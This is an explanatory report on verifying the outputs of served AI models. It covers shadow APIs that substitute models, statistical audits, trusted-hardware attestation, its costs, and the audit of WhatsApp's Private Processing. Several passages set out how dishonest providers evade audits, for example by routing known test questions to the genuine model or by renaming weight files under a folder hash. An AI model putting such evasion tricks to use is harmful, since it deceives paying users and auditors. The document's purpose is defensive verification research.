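# Trusted hardware and diverse committees as ways to verify the outputs of large AI models

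## What does it mean to verify an AI model's output?

Verifying an AI model's output means establishing which model produced it and whether the computation ran as promised. The problem exists because few people who use a large language model run it on their own machines. A model is essentially an enormous file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference, and it takes expensive chips. So a company, called the provider, keeps the weights on its servers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send a prompt and get text back. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, notes that the client "receives text and nothing else".

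Some sellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell models from companies such as OpenAI and Google at a discount or in countries those companies do not serve. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, and audited 24 endpoints (addresses that each claim to serve one named model) at three of the popular ones. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which sends crafted questions to an endpoint and compares its answers with those of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

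### The statement to be checked

Solberg writes the provider's claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the weights, x the input, r a sampling seed, y the output and F the procedure that turns the first three into the fourth. Take a user who asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" That question, with any hidden instructions the provider places in front of it, is x. The model works token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and at each step it uses W to give every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.20 and Melbourne 0.10. F then needs a rule for choosing. A common one lays the candidates end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that Canberra covers the stretch up to 0.70, Sydney the stretch from there to 0.90 and Melbourne the rest, and picks whichever one a random number lands on. The seed r determines that number. If it is 0.83, the reply y is "Sydney".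 For a longer reply, F adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step.

Solberg attaches two conditions. First, a public commitment must fix W in advance, since otherwise the provider could run any model and afterwards name the weights that suit it. Second, the server must not choose the seed r. If it could, the provider could try seeds until the number came out at 0.95, and answer "Melbourne" with every step of the arithmetic correct. The equation also assumes that F always gives the same result for the same inputs. This is not quite true of ordinary inference, because rounding varies with the hardware and the workload.

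### Provenance, integrity and quality

The answer "Sydney" is wrong, even though it satisfies y = F(W, x, r) exactly. This example helps distinguish three claims that people often conflate when they speak of "verified AI". Provenance is the claim that this model produced this output. Integrity is the claim that the computation was correct, on the input the user actually sent. Quality is the claim that the answer is true, or safe to act on.

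Any of these properties can fail while the others hold. A provider that substitutes a small model and runs it correctly violates provenance, even though the small model may still give the right answer, "Canberra". A provider that loads the advertised weights but silently drops the first half of a long document violates integrity. An honest provider that runs the right model correctly will still sometimes return a false answer.

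Worse answers do not prove that someone changed the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that lower accuracy, even a collapse like the one on MedQA, shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service but does not show why, because an unstable service could also produce a gap. They treat even a fingerprint match with another model as support for substitution, but not as proof.

Provenance is still indirectly relevant to quality. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, points out that proof of which version of a model is running would let a user or auditor know whether outside evaluators tested that version. If they tested a different one, their results may no longer apply.

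### How a provider can cheat

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proofs of commercial inference, lists the cheats that are common in practice. Most of them reduce the provider's computation, and together they affect every part of the equation except the seed.

| What the provider does | What no longer matches the claim |
|---|---|
| Serves a smaller, older or distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger one) | W |
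| Stores the weights in a coarser number format, such as 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16 | W |
| Skips layers, or uses fewer of the specialised sub-networks ("experts") that some models contain | F |
| Lets a small model draft the text and omits the large model's check of the draft | F |
| Shortens the context by dropping earlier turns or parts of a document | x |
| Changes the hidden prompt, or lowers the amount of reasoning the user paid for | x and the settings that go with it |
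| Returns a cached reply to an earlier, similar request | y, which nobody computed from this x and r |

Quantization, the use of coarser number formats, cuts memory and cost while changing the model's behaviour only slightly, and many providers use it openly. Whether an 8-bit copy counts as "the same model" depends on what the provider advertised. A commitment to the exact weights removes the ambiguity, because the 8-bit copy is a different file.

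### What the text alone can reveal

The easiest form of verification would need no help from the provider. A user would send questions and infer from the answers which model produced them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods against providers that try to avoid detection.

They first trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of quantized copies. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. In earlier work, classifiers of the same design had distinguished entirely different models about 98% of the time, so the method works only when the substitute writes differently. Asking the models to identify themselves did no better. They could name their family and developer, but gave their size or number format correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden prompt stating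 that they were Meta's LLaMA often changed even the name they gave.

A more careful method comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor collects completions from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and asks whether the two piles look like draws from one distribution. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

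where a and a′ are completions from the API, b and b′ come from the trusted copy, and k counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If completions resemble their own pile more than the other one, the value rises above zero. The auditor then shuffles the piles together many times to learn how large a value chance alone would produce. With this test Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, in summer 2024, differed from the weights Meta had released.

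Cai and colleagues tried the same test on a provider that sends only some requests to the cheaper model. They set the threshold so that the test flags an honest provider 5% of the time, then measured its power, the chance that it flags a cheating one. For Llama models with 70 billion weights, power fell to about 5% once the 8-bit copy answered 20% of requests, so the test flagged cheating providers no more often than honest ones. For models with 7 or 8 billion weights, power stayed below 20% even when the 8-bit copy answered every request. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. The revised abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable", including those that use the token probabilities some APIs return, and recommends trusted hardware.

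Work from 2026 has moved the limits without removing them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present IRIS, an audit that asks an endpoint for random digits or strings. Models are poor sources of randomness, and each has its own biases. Call a reply a "tell" if the genuine model would almost never give it. If a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute, and the substitute gives a tell with probability q, then m requests all pass without one with probability (1 − εq)^m. To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the auditor needs about

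m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With 10% substitution, a tell in half of the substitute's replies and a 5% chance of a miss, that comes to 60. When the substitute closely resembles the genuine model there are no clean tells, and the cost grows with 1/ε² instead, so that halving the substitution rate quadruples the number of requests. In trials on 17 commercial and open models, with 80 requests per audit, IRIS caught 30% substitution 85% of the time. That average covers 218 of 272 pairings of claimed model and substitute. The other 54 were hard cases, many of them close relatives, and a close relative is what a careful cheat would choose.

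*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents the most sensitive text-only test so far. The auditor holds the weights of the claimed model and uses them to score how surprising each returned text is. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift the scores of a whole batch, so the auditor first finds the sampling temperature (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is) that centres the batch's scores on zero. Replies that still lie more than three standard deviations out count as suspicious, and the auditor compares their number with a threshold drawn from many legitimate configurations. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test's power (its probability of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test had no power in the main short-reply comparisons once Mei and colleagues had calibrated it to tolerate the same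 honest variation. The same was true of the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which ranks each reply among locally generated ones.

*API-TAIL* also has limitations that matter as much as this gain. It almost never detected one deployment of the claimed model's previous release on long replies, with power of at most 0.07 even when that deployment answered a quarter of the requests. It counts 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate, so it is not designed to detect quantization. Auditors can run it only on models whose weights are available, which excludes most of the strongest commercial models.

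None of these tests detects reduced reasoning effort, because the right model still writes the answer. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) introduces SWAP, a test for reduced effort that needs no reference copy. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort the user paid for and once at a lower one. If the seller has cut the paid request to the lower level, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and seven wins in a row for the paid request would have a probability of (1/2)^7, or 0.8%. A long enough run of wins therefore certifies the service. Six of seven commercial resellers failed certification on at least one model. Some had raised the effort on lower-effort requests, which increases the number of tokens they can bill. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, since 7 of the 27 models in the main evaluation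 could not earn a certificate at all. A seller that cut "max" to "medium" could also pass, because its answers would still beat those from a control request at "low".

Even a perfect test of this type could only describe a batch of replies. If a provider substitutes another model for some requests, the substitution can't be reliably detected from any single reply. A user who must act on one answer needs evidence about that answer, which has to come from the provider's side.

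### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Nearly every scheme for attaching evidence to an output uses the same three tools.

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same string, a change to a single weight gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who holds the string can therefore recognise the file. For a model of many gigabytes, it helps to cut the file into blocks, hash each block, then hash groups of those hashes until one "root" hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets someone check one block without rereading the rest. Tinfoil (2026) describes using it on model weights and publishing the root.

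A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed a particular message, unaltered. Mail domains already sign outgoing email, and receivers look up the domain's public key to check the signature. A draft that one contributor sent to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, proposes signing AI outputs in the same way. A signature would expose a router that altered a reply on the way, but not a provider that signed a false statement. Song dismisses signed receipts because the signer is the party under suspicion.

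A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data before anyone relies on it. It must be binding, meaning the publisher cannot later produce different data that fits the same value. It can also be hiding, meaning the value reveals nothing about the data. For an open model, a Merkle root is enough, and Solberg notes that anyone can recompute it from the downloaded weights. A company with secret weights needs a hiding commitment, which mixes random values into the data before hashing. Song's design commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompt and sampling rule, so a provider could not change the prompt without changing the published value.

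A commitment fixes W in y = F(W, x, r) but does not show that the provider used W to compute y. Three kinds of evidence can show this, and each requires the user to trust something different. A trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's owner, can sign a statement of which software it loaded. The user must trust the chip's manufacturer. A committee of separate parties or separate models certifies an output when enough members approve it. The user must trust that enough of them are honest and that they do not all fail from the same cause. A cryptographic proof of inference, such as those that Anthropic's prototype FlashProve generates, is a file that anyone can check against the commitment without seeing the weights. The user does not have to trust any party, only the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to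 solve. Hardware and proofs address provenance and integrity, but only a committee whose members judge the answer itself can help assess its quality.

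## How does trusted hardware certify an inference result?

Trusted hardware certifies a result in two stages. The chip signs a description of the software it has loaded, and that software then signs each reply with its own key. Unlike the key behind a provider's ordinary signed receipt, this key belongs to a program the client can identify, in memory the provider cannot read or change.

### Starting and measuring the virtual machine

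A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, simulated computers that each have their own operating system, under a control program called the hypervisor. Ordinarily the hypervisor can read all their memory. Two processor features, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, prevent this for selected "confidential" virtual machines by encrypting their memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from restoring an old page of memory or swapping two pages. SEV-SNP therefore also checks that each page is where it belongs, according to *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), Meta's white paper on the system behind WhatsApp's private AI features.

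Older designs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program in a small amount of memory, and developers had to write software specially for them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a confidential virtual machine runs ordinary software. This made the method practical for language models.

Isolation does little for the client if the provider can secretly choose what runs inside. So the processor measures the machine as it starts, hashing each piece of software before it runs. In Meta's system, an AMD processor first hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's settings and a small startup file system. The startup file system contains the main file system's expected hash and uses it to check that file system. An agent in the main file system then checks the application. Each layer checks the next,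 so the first hash indirectly fixes the rest.

Intel's processors also keep running records, in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. When the machine loads a component c, the register changes from R to

R′ = H(R ‖ H(c))

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Suppose a provider loads an altered kernel. The register now holds a different value, and no later program can steer it back to the expected one without breaking the hash function.

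If a measurement leaves out a setting that affects the program's behaviour, the provider can change that setting without changing the hash. Gloria Z reports that this weakness was a main theme of an outside audit of the WhatsApp system.

### The GPU and the weights

Most of the arithmetic happens on a GPU, but the processor's measurement does not cover the GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 address this with a confidential mode. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, measures it, and signs a report with its own key. In Meta's system, the virtual machine fetches this report during startup, compares it with NVIDIA's published reference values, and shuts down if they differ. If they match, the GPU's driver opens an encrypted connection between the processor and the GPU.

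That startup check links the two attestations. The code that inspects the GPU is part of the measured software, so a client who recognises the measurement knows that the machine would not have gone into service if its GPU had failed the check. Another method sends both pieces of evidence to an outside service, which returns one signed token covering both. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open research system for confidential inference that uses Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, for this purpose.

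A system can also use GPUs without a confidential mode, but this is less secure. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the AI company Anthropic, describes attaching such a GPU to the processor's protected environment. Data then travels between the two unencrypted, and the paper calls the arrangement "not airtight".

The weights need a separate step because they are large and the same inference program may load different models. Cai and colleagues propose that the measured program hash the weights as it loads them. A user can compare this hash with that of the public file if the model is open, but for a secret model the hash shows only that a given name always refers to the same file. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, have the program hash the weights once at startup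 and reuse the result for every request.

The hash must cover the weights in their final form, or the measured configuration must fix how they are converted. Otherwise, a program could hash the advertised 16-bit file and then convert the weights to 4 bits while loading them, so the user would get a quantized model even though the hash was correct. Gloria Z adds that a scheme that does not specify the order of the values could give two different models the same hash, even if the hash function itself has no flaw.

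Attestation can also protect the weights from the company that hosts them. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the host stores the weights encrypted, and a separate key server holds the decryption key. The protected program sends the key server an attestation that contains a fresh public key. The server checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back, so only the attested program can decrypt the weights. This protects the model's owner, but a user learns which model is running only if the program also reports the weights' hash.

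### The signed report and the client's checks

The client begins by sending a nonce, a random value that it has never used before. Inside the virtual machine, the program has already generated a key pair, and the private half never leaves. The program gives the processor a short value to include in its report, typically

D = H(nonce ‖ public key)

and the processor signs the report, which contains the measurements, the security settings and D. AMD derives the signing key from a secret in the chip combined with the version numbers of its firmware. A machine with outdated firmware therefore has a different key and cannot pass itself off as an updated one.

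The client then makes three checks.

1. It follows the report's signature through a chain of certificates to the manufacturer's root key, which confirms that a genuine processor produced the report.
2. It compares the measurements with reference values for software it is willing to trust. It also checks that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent enough.
3. It recomputes D from the nonce and the public key it received. If the values match, the report is fresh and the key came from the measured machine.

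Without the third check, an operator could relay a genuine report from one machine and attach its own key to it. If all three checks succeed, the client uses the public key to set up encryption and sends the prompt; otherwise, it sends nothing.

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, publishes the reference values for its encrypted service in signed releases, along with source code from which outsiders can rebuild the software and recompute the hashes. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* also describes two ways to keep the evidence fresh. On AMD machines, software on the customer's side sends its own nonce and inspects the raw evidence. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority inspects the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. Many requests can share one token, which saves time, but the customer must trust Intel's service to check the evidence properly.

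### Binding a reply to the report

After these steps, the client has an encrypted connection to a known program. A reply that decrypts correctly must have come from that program, which is enough to convince the user. But the user cannot use it to prove the reply's origin to anyone else, because both ends of the connection hold the same session key and the user could have fabricated the exchange. Saving the attestation with the transcript does not help, since the attestation shows only that a certain server was running at about that time.

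The program has to sign the reply as well. In simplified form, the signature in Duddu and He's design is

σ = Sign(H(W), H(x), H(y), nonce)

where W is the weights, x the input, including any hidden prompt, and y the output. The private key that makes σ stays inside the virtual machine, and the hardware report certifies the matching public key. To check a certificate, a third party verifies the report, uses the public key in it to verify σ, and recomputes the hashes of the question and the answer. If part of the input is secret, such as the provider's hidden prompt, the checker compares its hash with a commitment that the provider published earlier. The input hash also exposes a provider that drops half of a document on the way to the machine, because the user's own hash of the document will not match.

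In principle, the processor could sign every reply itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) models attested execution this way, with a "quote" that binds the measurement, the input and the output. It calls the scheme unforgeable if an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a valid quote for a combination that no protected program produced. But hardware reports are slow. Collecting and verifying the processor and GPU evidence takes about two seconds in *OpenPcc*'s prototype. Duddu and He therefore have the hardware certify a signing key once, so that each reply then needs only an ordinary signature.

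They also use a Merkle tree to cover many replies with one hardware report. Take four users, A to D, and let L stand for the hash of one user's request and reply. The program computes

root = H( H(L_A ‖ L_B) ‖ H(L_C ‖ L_D) )

and the processor signs the root. User C receives L_D and H(L_A ‖ L_B), combines them with L_C, and checks that the result equals the signed root. With random values mixed into each L, user C learns nothing about the other three conversations.

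Such certificates can support an appeal against an automated decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a system in which a model scores funding applications. The protected program hashes everything the model received, including the hidden instructions and the scoring rubric. It then hashes the scores and signs both hashes and a timestamp from an outside authority. An auditor could later confirm which input led to which scores without seeing the model's weights.

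The signature above does not cover the random seed r from y = F(W, x, r). The program can draw r inside the virtual machine, where the provider cannot set it. But a provider that can read the replies could submit the same question several times, get a validly signed reply each time, and pass on the one it prefers. End-to-end encryption prevents this because the provider cannot tell the replies apart.

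It also matters which machine signs. Some services protect only a gateway, a server that passes requests on to models elsewhere. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* describes a gateway that signs every response inside protected hardware. This signature shows that nobody altered the text after it left the gateway, but it identifies the model only if the gateway has checked an attestation from the machine that ran the model. Phala, which offers a similar gateway, notes that its evidence about the machines behind the gateway varies by provider. The signed record in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) also covers the gateway's path, and lets the user check the bill as well as the text.

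### A certificate field by field

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and an Intel virtual machine with one H100 returns "Sydney". The table lists what a full certificate for that output would contain. The hardware fields follow the list in Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, and the last two rows add the hashes from Duddu and He's design.

| Field | What it proves | What it leaves open |
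|---|---|---|
| Signature leading to Intel's root key | A key that Intel certified for a genuine processor signed the report | Whether someone has extracted that key, for example by tapping the memory bus |
| Debug mode: off | The host cannot use debugging tools to look inside | What the host can infer from timing and patterns of memory access |
| Firmware status: up to date | The processor has Intel's latest security fixes | Flaws that nobody has reported yet |
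| Registers MRTD and RTMR0 | Which virtual firmware started the machine, and with what settings | Everything the machine loaded afterwards |
| Registers RTMR1 and RTMR2 | Which kernel, startup settings and operating system it loaded | Whether an attacker has since exploited a bug in them |
| Register RTMR3 | Which inference software and configuration it loaded | Whether that software does what the provider claims |
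| GPU report: H100, secure boot on, debug off, measurements match | A genuine NVIDIA GPU is running approved firmware | Which model the GPU is running |
| Report data: hash of nonce and public key | The report is fresh, and the key came from this machine | What the program will sign with the key |
| Hash of the weights | The program loaded this exact file | Which model the file contains, unless someone has published its hash |
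| Hashes of input and output, with signature | The program returned "Sydney" to this exact question | Whether the answer is true |

Without the last row, the evidence describes a server that could have given any answer.

### How existing designs apply the chain

The designs with the most detailed public documents were built to protect privacy by stopping the operator from reading prompts, not to certify outputs for third parties.

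The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out principles and a reference design, not a product. The protected program in this design is a generic loader that receives a model and an input and returns an output. It contains no secrets, so every party can inspect it. Inspecting the source code is not enough if one party compiles it alone, since that party could slip in a change. The paper's preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results byte for byte.

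Meta's Private Processing summarises unread WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. For each new connection, a virtual machine creates a key pair and a certificate containing the hardware report, and the phone checks the certificate and the report before it sends anything. One virtual machine coordinates the work and others run the models, and they verify one another's attestations in the same way. Meta records the hash of each component in a log kept by Cloudflare, an outside company, and the phone refuses components not in the log. Researchers can inspect the programs but not the weights or the hidden prompts. A user can therefore confirm that a reply came from some model that Meta has logged, but not which model or whether anyone outside Meta has tested it.

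Cohere's encrypted service is closer to what a customer needs for provenance, because it runs open models, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can hash. Each response includes an attestation certificate. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the certificate covers the policy, processor, GPU and software of the environment that served the response, and customers can verify past requests. That description matches every row of the table up to the weights, but it does not mention a signature on the reply's text. Cohere also warns customers not to rely on the green shield in its web app, because nothing connects it to the machine that handled a particular request.

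*OpenPcc* criticizes Apple's Private Cloud Compute because the company that runs the service also makes the chips that attest to it. OpenPcc instead uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware that any provider can buy, so the operator and the manufacturers are separate companies. The system encrypts its replies but does not sign them. The prototype starts from a standard Debian image and does not yet have the design's reproducible build, which would let outsiders recompute its measurements. The security analysis relies on measurements of the firmware, kernel and application, but the firmware measurement is the only one from the processor that the paper lists among the client's checks. A client that checked nothing further would not detect a modified inference program.

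Many users of leading commercial models have no attestation to check. Google, for example, rents out confidential virtual machines. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical controls on AI systems, found that as of May 2026 Google did not document them as available for serving its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud AI platform.

### What confidential inference costs

The slowdown is usually a few percent, though badly configured software can raise it above a third. These are the main published measurements, each comparing the same hardware with and without protection.

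| Source | Model and hardware | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, one H100 | 1 request at a time | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, one H100 | 64 at a time | 2.9% |
| *OpenPcc* | Llama-3 8B, one H100 | 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size | 3.8% (median) |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, unmodified software | 16 to 64 at a time | 34% to 39% |
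| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B (quantized), one B200, patched software | 1 to 32 at a time | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), four B200s | 32 at a time | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 32 at a time | about 3% |

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, report the B200 figures in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They traced the slowdown to communication, since the GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. Encrypting each command the processor sends to the GPU adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, a model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 such commands per step, with each step producing one token for each of eight requests. Encryption added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51 milliseconds, which cut throughput by a third.

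The extra time is nearly the same no matter how many requests share the step, so it matters less on a busy server. This probably explains why Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller loss at 64 requests than at one. Software can also reduce the number of commands by recording a sequence of GPU operations and launching it with a single command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, this reduced the penalty per step from 141% to 4%.

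The losses above a third had a different cause. Inference software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the standard software had to wait for each copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU.

Users also notice the delay before the first token. In the *OpenPcc* tests, the median increase was 6.7%. The worst case was 28.9%, for a single request with a 32-token prompt, where the GPU has so little work that fixed overhead dominates. A full attestation adds another two seconds when a session starts, but the client can reuse the result for up to five minutes. Spread over 100 requests, the attestation adds about 22 milliseconds to each.

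Most of these tests used models far smaller than the best commercial ones, but Asad and Grunseid also tested a model with 397 billion weights on eight B200s. Throughput fell by 11.1% with inputs of about 4,000 tokens and by 1.9% with inputs of about 32,000. They used short replies and a setup chosen to compare ways of dividing the model, so a production service might do better. They did not measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the virtual machines.

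### Models that do not fit in one machine

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 4 terabytes. A B200 GPU has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone would need 22 GPUs, or three servers with eight GPUs each. The model would fit in one server if its weights were stored at 4 bits each, but they would no longer match a commitment to the 16-bit file. Gloria Z lists the size of frontier models among the main practical obstacles to attested inference.

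GPUs that share a model within one server exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On H100s this traffic is unencrypted, and Meta acknowledges that someone might intercept it, although the link's speed and the lack of commercial tapping equipment make this hard. The newer B200 encrypts NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduces the link's bandwidth by 10% to 18%, which is why the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 was larger on eight GPUs than on four. Available services lag behind the hardware. Cohere's encrypted service, for example, runs on H100s, and the company is still adding larger models.

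Asad and Grunseid call confidential inference structurally harder across servers than within one, though they did not measure it. Fast clusters let a network card write directly into a GPU's memory, but *OpenPcc* notes that confidential mode rejects writes from outside the virtual machine. If the traffic has to go through the processor instead, it is limited by the encrypted path between processor and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on that path, against 156 for a common exchange among four GPUs over encrypted NVLink.

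A certificate for such a model would also have to cover every server involved. If three servers each hold a third of the weights, a signature from the last one shows only that it processed whatever the others sent. Each server could verify the others' attestations before exchanging data, as the virtual machines in Meta's system do, and the measured software could refuse to run unless those checks passed. The client would then need to check only one report and a list of the hashes for each part of the weights. *OpenPcc* describes a token that covers one processor and one GPU, but leaves open how a report should describe a model that spans several machines.

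## What must be true for an attestation to be worth believing?

A client that verifies an attestation learns that a particular key signed a particular set of measurements. The client must also rely on the assumptions below to conclude that a particular program produced the answer it received. Most of these assumptions can fail even when all of the client's checks pass.

| Assumption | Who could break it | Would the client notice? |
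|---|---|---|
| Only genuine, uncompromised chips hold certified keys | The manufacturer, or someone who has extracted a chip's key | No, unless the client knows which chips to refuse |
| The manufacturer's closed firmware isolates and measures the machine correctly | The manufacturer, or an attacker who exploits a flaw | Only if the flaw is known and the client insists on newer firmware |
| The measurement covers everything that affects the program | The operator, by supplying inputs that nobody measures | No |
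| The reference values belong to trustworthy software | Whoever publishes them, usually the provider | No, though outsiders may find out later from a public log |
| Outsiders can rebuild and inspect that software | The provider, or one engineer who alters a build | No |
| The report is fresh | Someone who once stole a key from an attested machine | Yes, if the client sends a nonce and checks it |
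| The connection ends in the attested machine | Someone who has that machine's private key | Not with the usual methods |

### The manufacturer's keys and firmware

A client verifies a hardware report by following a chain of signatures back to the manufacturer's root key. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS's test of Intel's TDX with an NVIDIA H100 on Google Cloud, describes the steps in that chain. An attestation key signs the report, and a certification key specific to the processor signs the attestation key. Intel has access to the private half of the certification key, so it could certify an attestation key for a nonexistent machine, and the client would see a valid chain.

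CENSUS advises clients to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on the verdict of Intel's attestation service. This helps catch the service's mistakes, but a manufacturer that forged a report would fill in the measurements clients expect. CENSUS does not suggest that Intel has ever forged a report.

Firmware requires similar trust. An Intel program called the TDX module isolates virtual machines from the hypervisor. The report includes the module's hash, but in April 2025 outsiders had no official way to rebuild the module and recompute that hash. Intel was more open about the program that signs the reports. CENSUS rebuilt that program from public source code and got the expected result.

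The GPU's report covers its firmware but not its driver, which runs in the virtual machine and sets up the encrypted link to the GPU. If the processor's measurement leaves out the driver, a malicious driver could undermine that link while the GPU's report remains valid.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

The best public evidence on the other assumptions comes from an audit of Private Processing, the WhatsApp service described in the previous section. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test whether the system would keep messages secret even from Meta's own staff (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit in February 2025, with access to the source code and deployed machines. They did not attempt physical attacks or review the AMD and NVIDIA firmware. Meta also commissioned a second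 review, covering the message-summary feature, from NCC Group (*Public Report*, 2025).

Hess and colleagues reported 28 findings, eight of them of high severity. Before the launch, Meta resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were all of low or informational severity. A later blog post, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, but the audit's table lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved.

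The auditors were concerned with privacy, but the same flaws would undermine a certificate of inference, because code that can read messages inside the protected machine can also change the replies.

### Inputs that nobody measured

Two of the high-severity findings concerned data that entered the virtual machine without affecting its measurement. One was a settings file from the host that could make the machine run additional code. The other was a set of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to an operating system as it starts. These tables can contain instructions, which the operating system would have allowed to access protected memory.

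In either case, the user's phone would have received a valid attestation with the expected values. It would then have encrypted the messages and sent them to a machine where an insider's code could read them.

Meta's system now accepts only a limited set of characters in the settings and rejects variables known to be dangerous. A modified boot loader also checks the ACPI tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement. The second fix is stronger, because filtering settings works only if the designers have thought of every dangerous one. Trail of Bits recommends that developers either measure everything the machine loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

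In AI systems, the model files are another weak point. Meta stored its weights in Python's "pickle" format, which can run code when a program opens the file. Outside researchers can't inspect Meta's weights, so they would have had little chance of finding such code. Meta now uses a format that avoids this risk. The auditors also found that the machines running the models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Meta's current white paper includes the startup check described in the previous section.

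### Reference values and public logs

Matching a measurement to a reference value is useful only if the reference value belongs to trustworthy software. The provider usually publishes the reference values, and it could publish one for a program that leaks prompts or swaps models. A public log is meant to discourage this. WhatsApp accepts only software that Cloudflare has recorded, so Meta cannot deploy a bad release without leaving evidence. The blog Unmitigated Risk praises Apple's Private Cloud Compute for the same approach. Apple logs every production build, and its devices refuse servers whose measurements do not match the log.

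A log can deter a bad release but does not prevent one. Hess and colleagues applied a standard they call "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to be present as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. A user who needs to rely on an answer today therefore has no guarantee that the code behind it is free of malicious changes.

Several findings show how easily a log can fail to provide even that:

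- WhatsApp did not check which log an entry came from. A malicious release could have been in a test log that nobody monitored.
- Entries never expired, so an insider could have redeployed an old release with a known flaw.
- When the auditors altered a logged file, the check failed as it should, but the main service started anyway.

Meta fixed all three. According to its October 2026 white paper, entries for the base system now expire after weeks and those for models after months. Meta also publishes a list of revoked releases every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after a day.

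A fourth finding bears directly on which model produced an answer. Meta keeps models and hidden prompts in folders, and logs one hash for each folder. For a folder with two files, the hash was

digest = H( H(file 1) ‖ H(file 2) )

where the files are in alphabetical order. The formula covers what the files contain but not what they are called. An insider could therefore rename the files so that the machine loaded a different one as its model, and the folder would still match the log.

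The audit's summary says that Meta resolved this problem, but the detailed entry marks it as unresolved. Meta replied that these folders cannot introduce unmeasured code. That addresses much of the privacy risk, but it does not help a user who wants to know which model answered, because swapping one data file for another requires no unmeasured code.

Outsiders also have to trust Cloudflare, which keeps the log. Meta describes it as a simple log rather than one built on a Merkle tree, which would let outsiders verify that nobody has removed or rewritten earlier entries.

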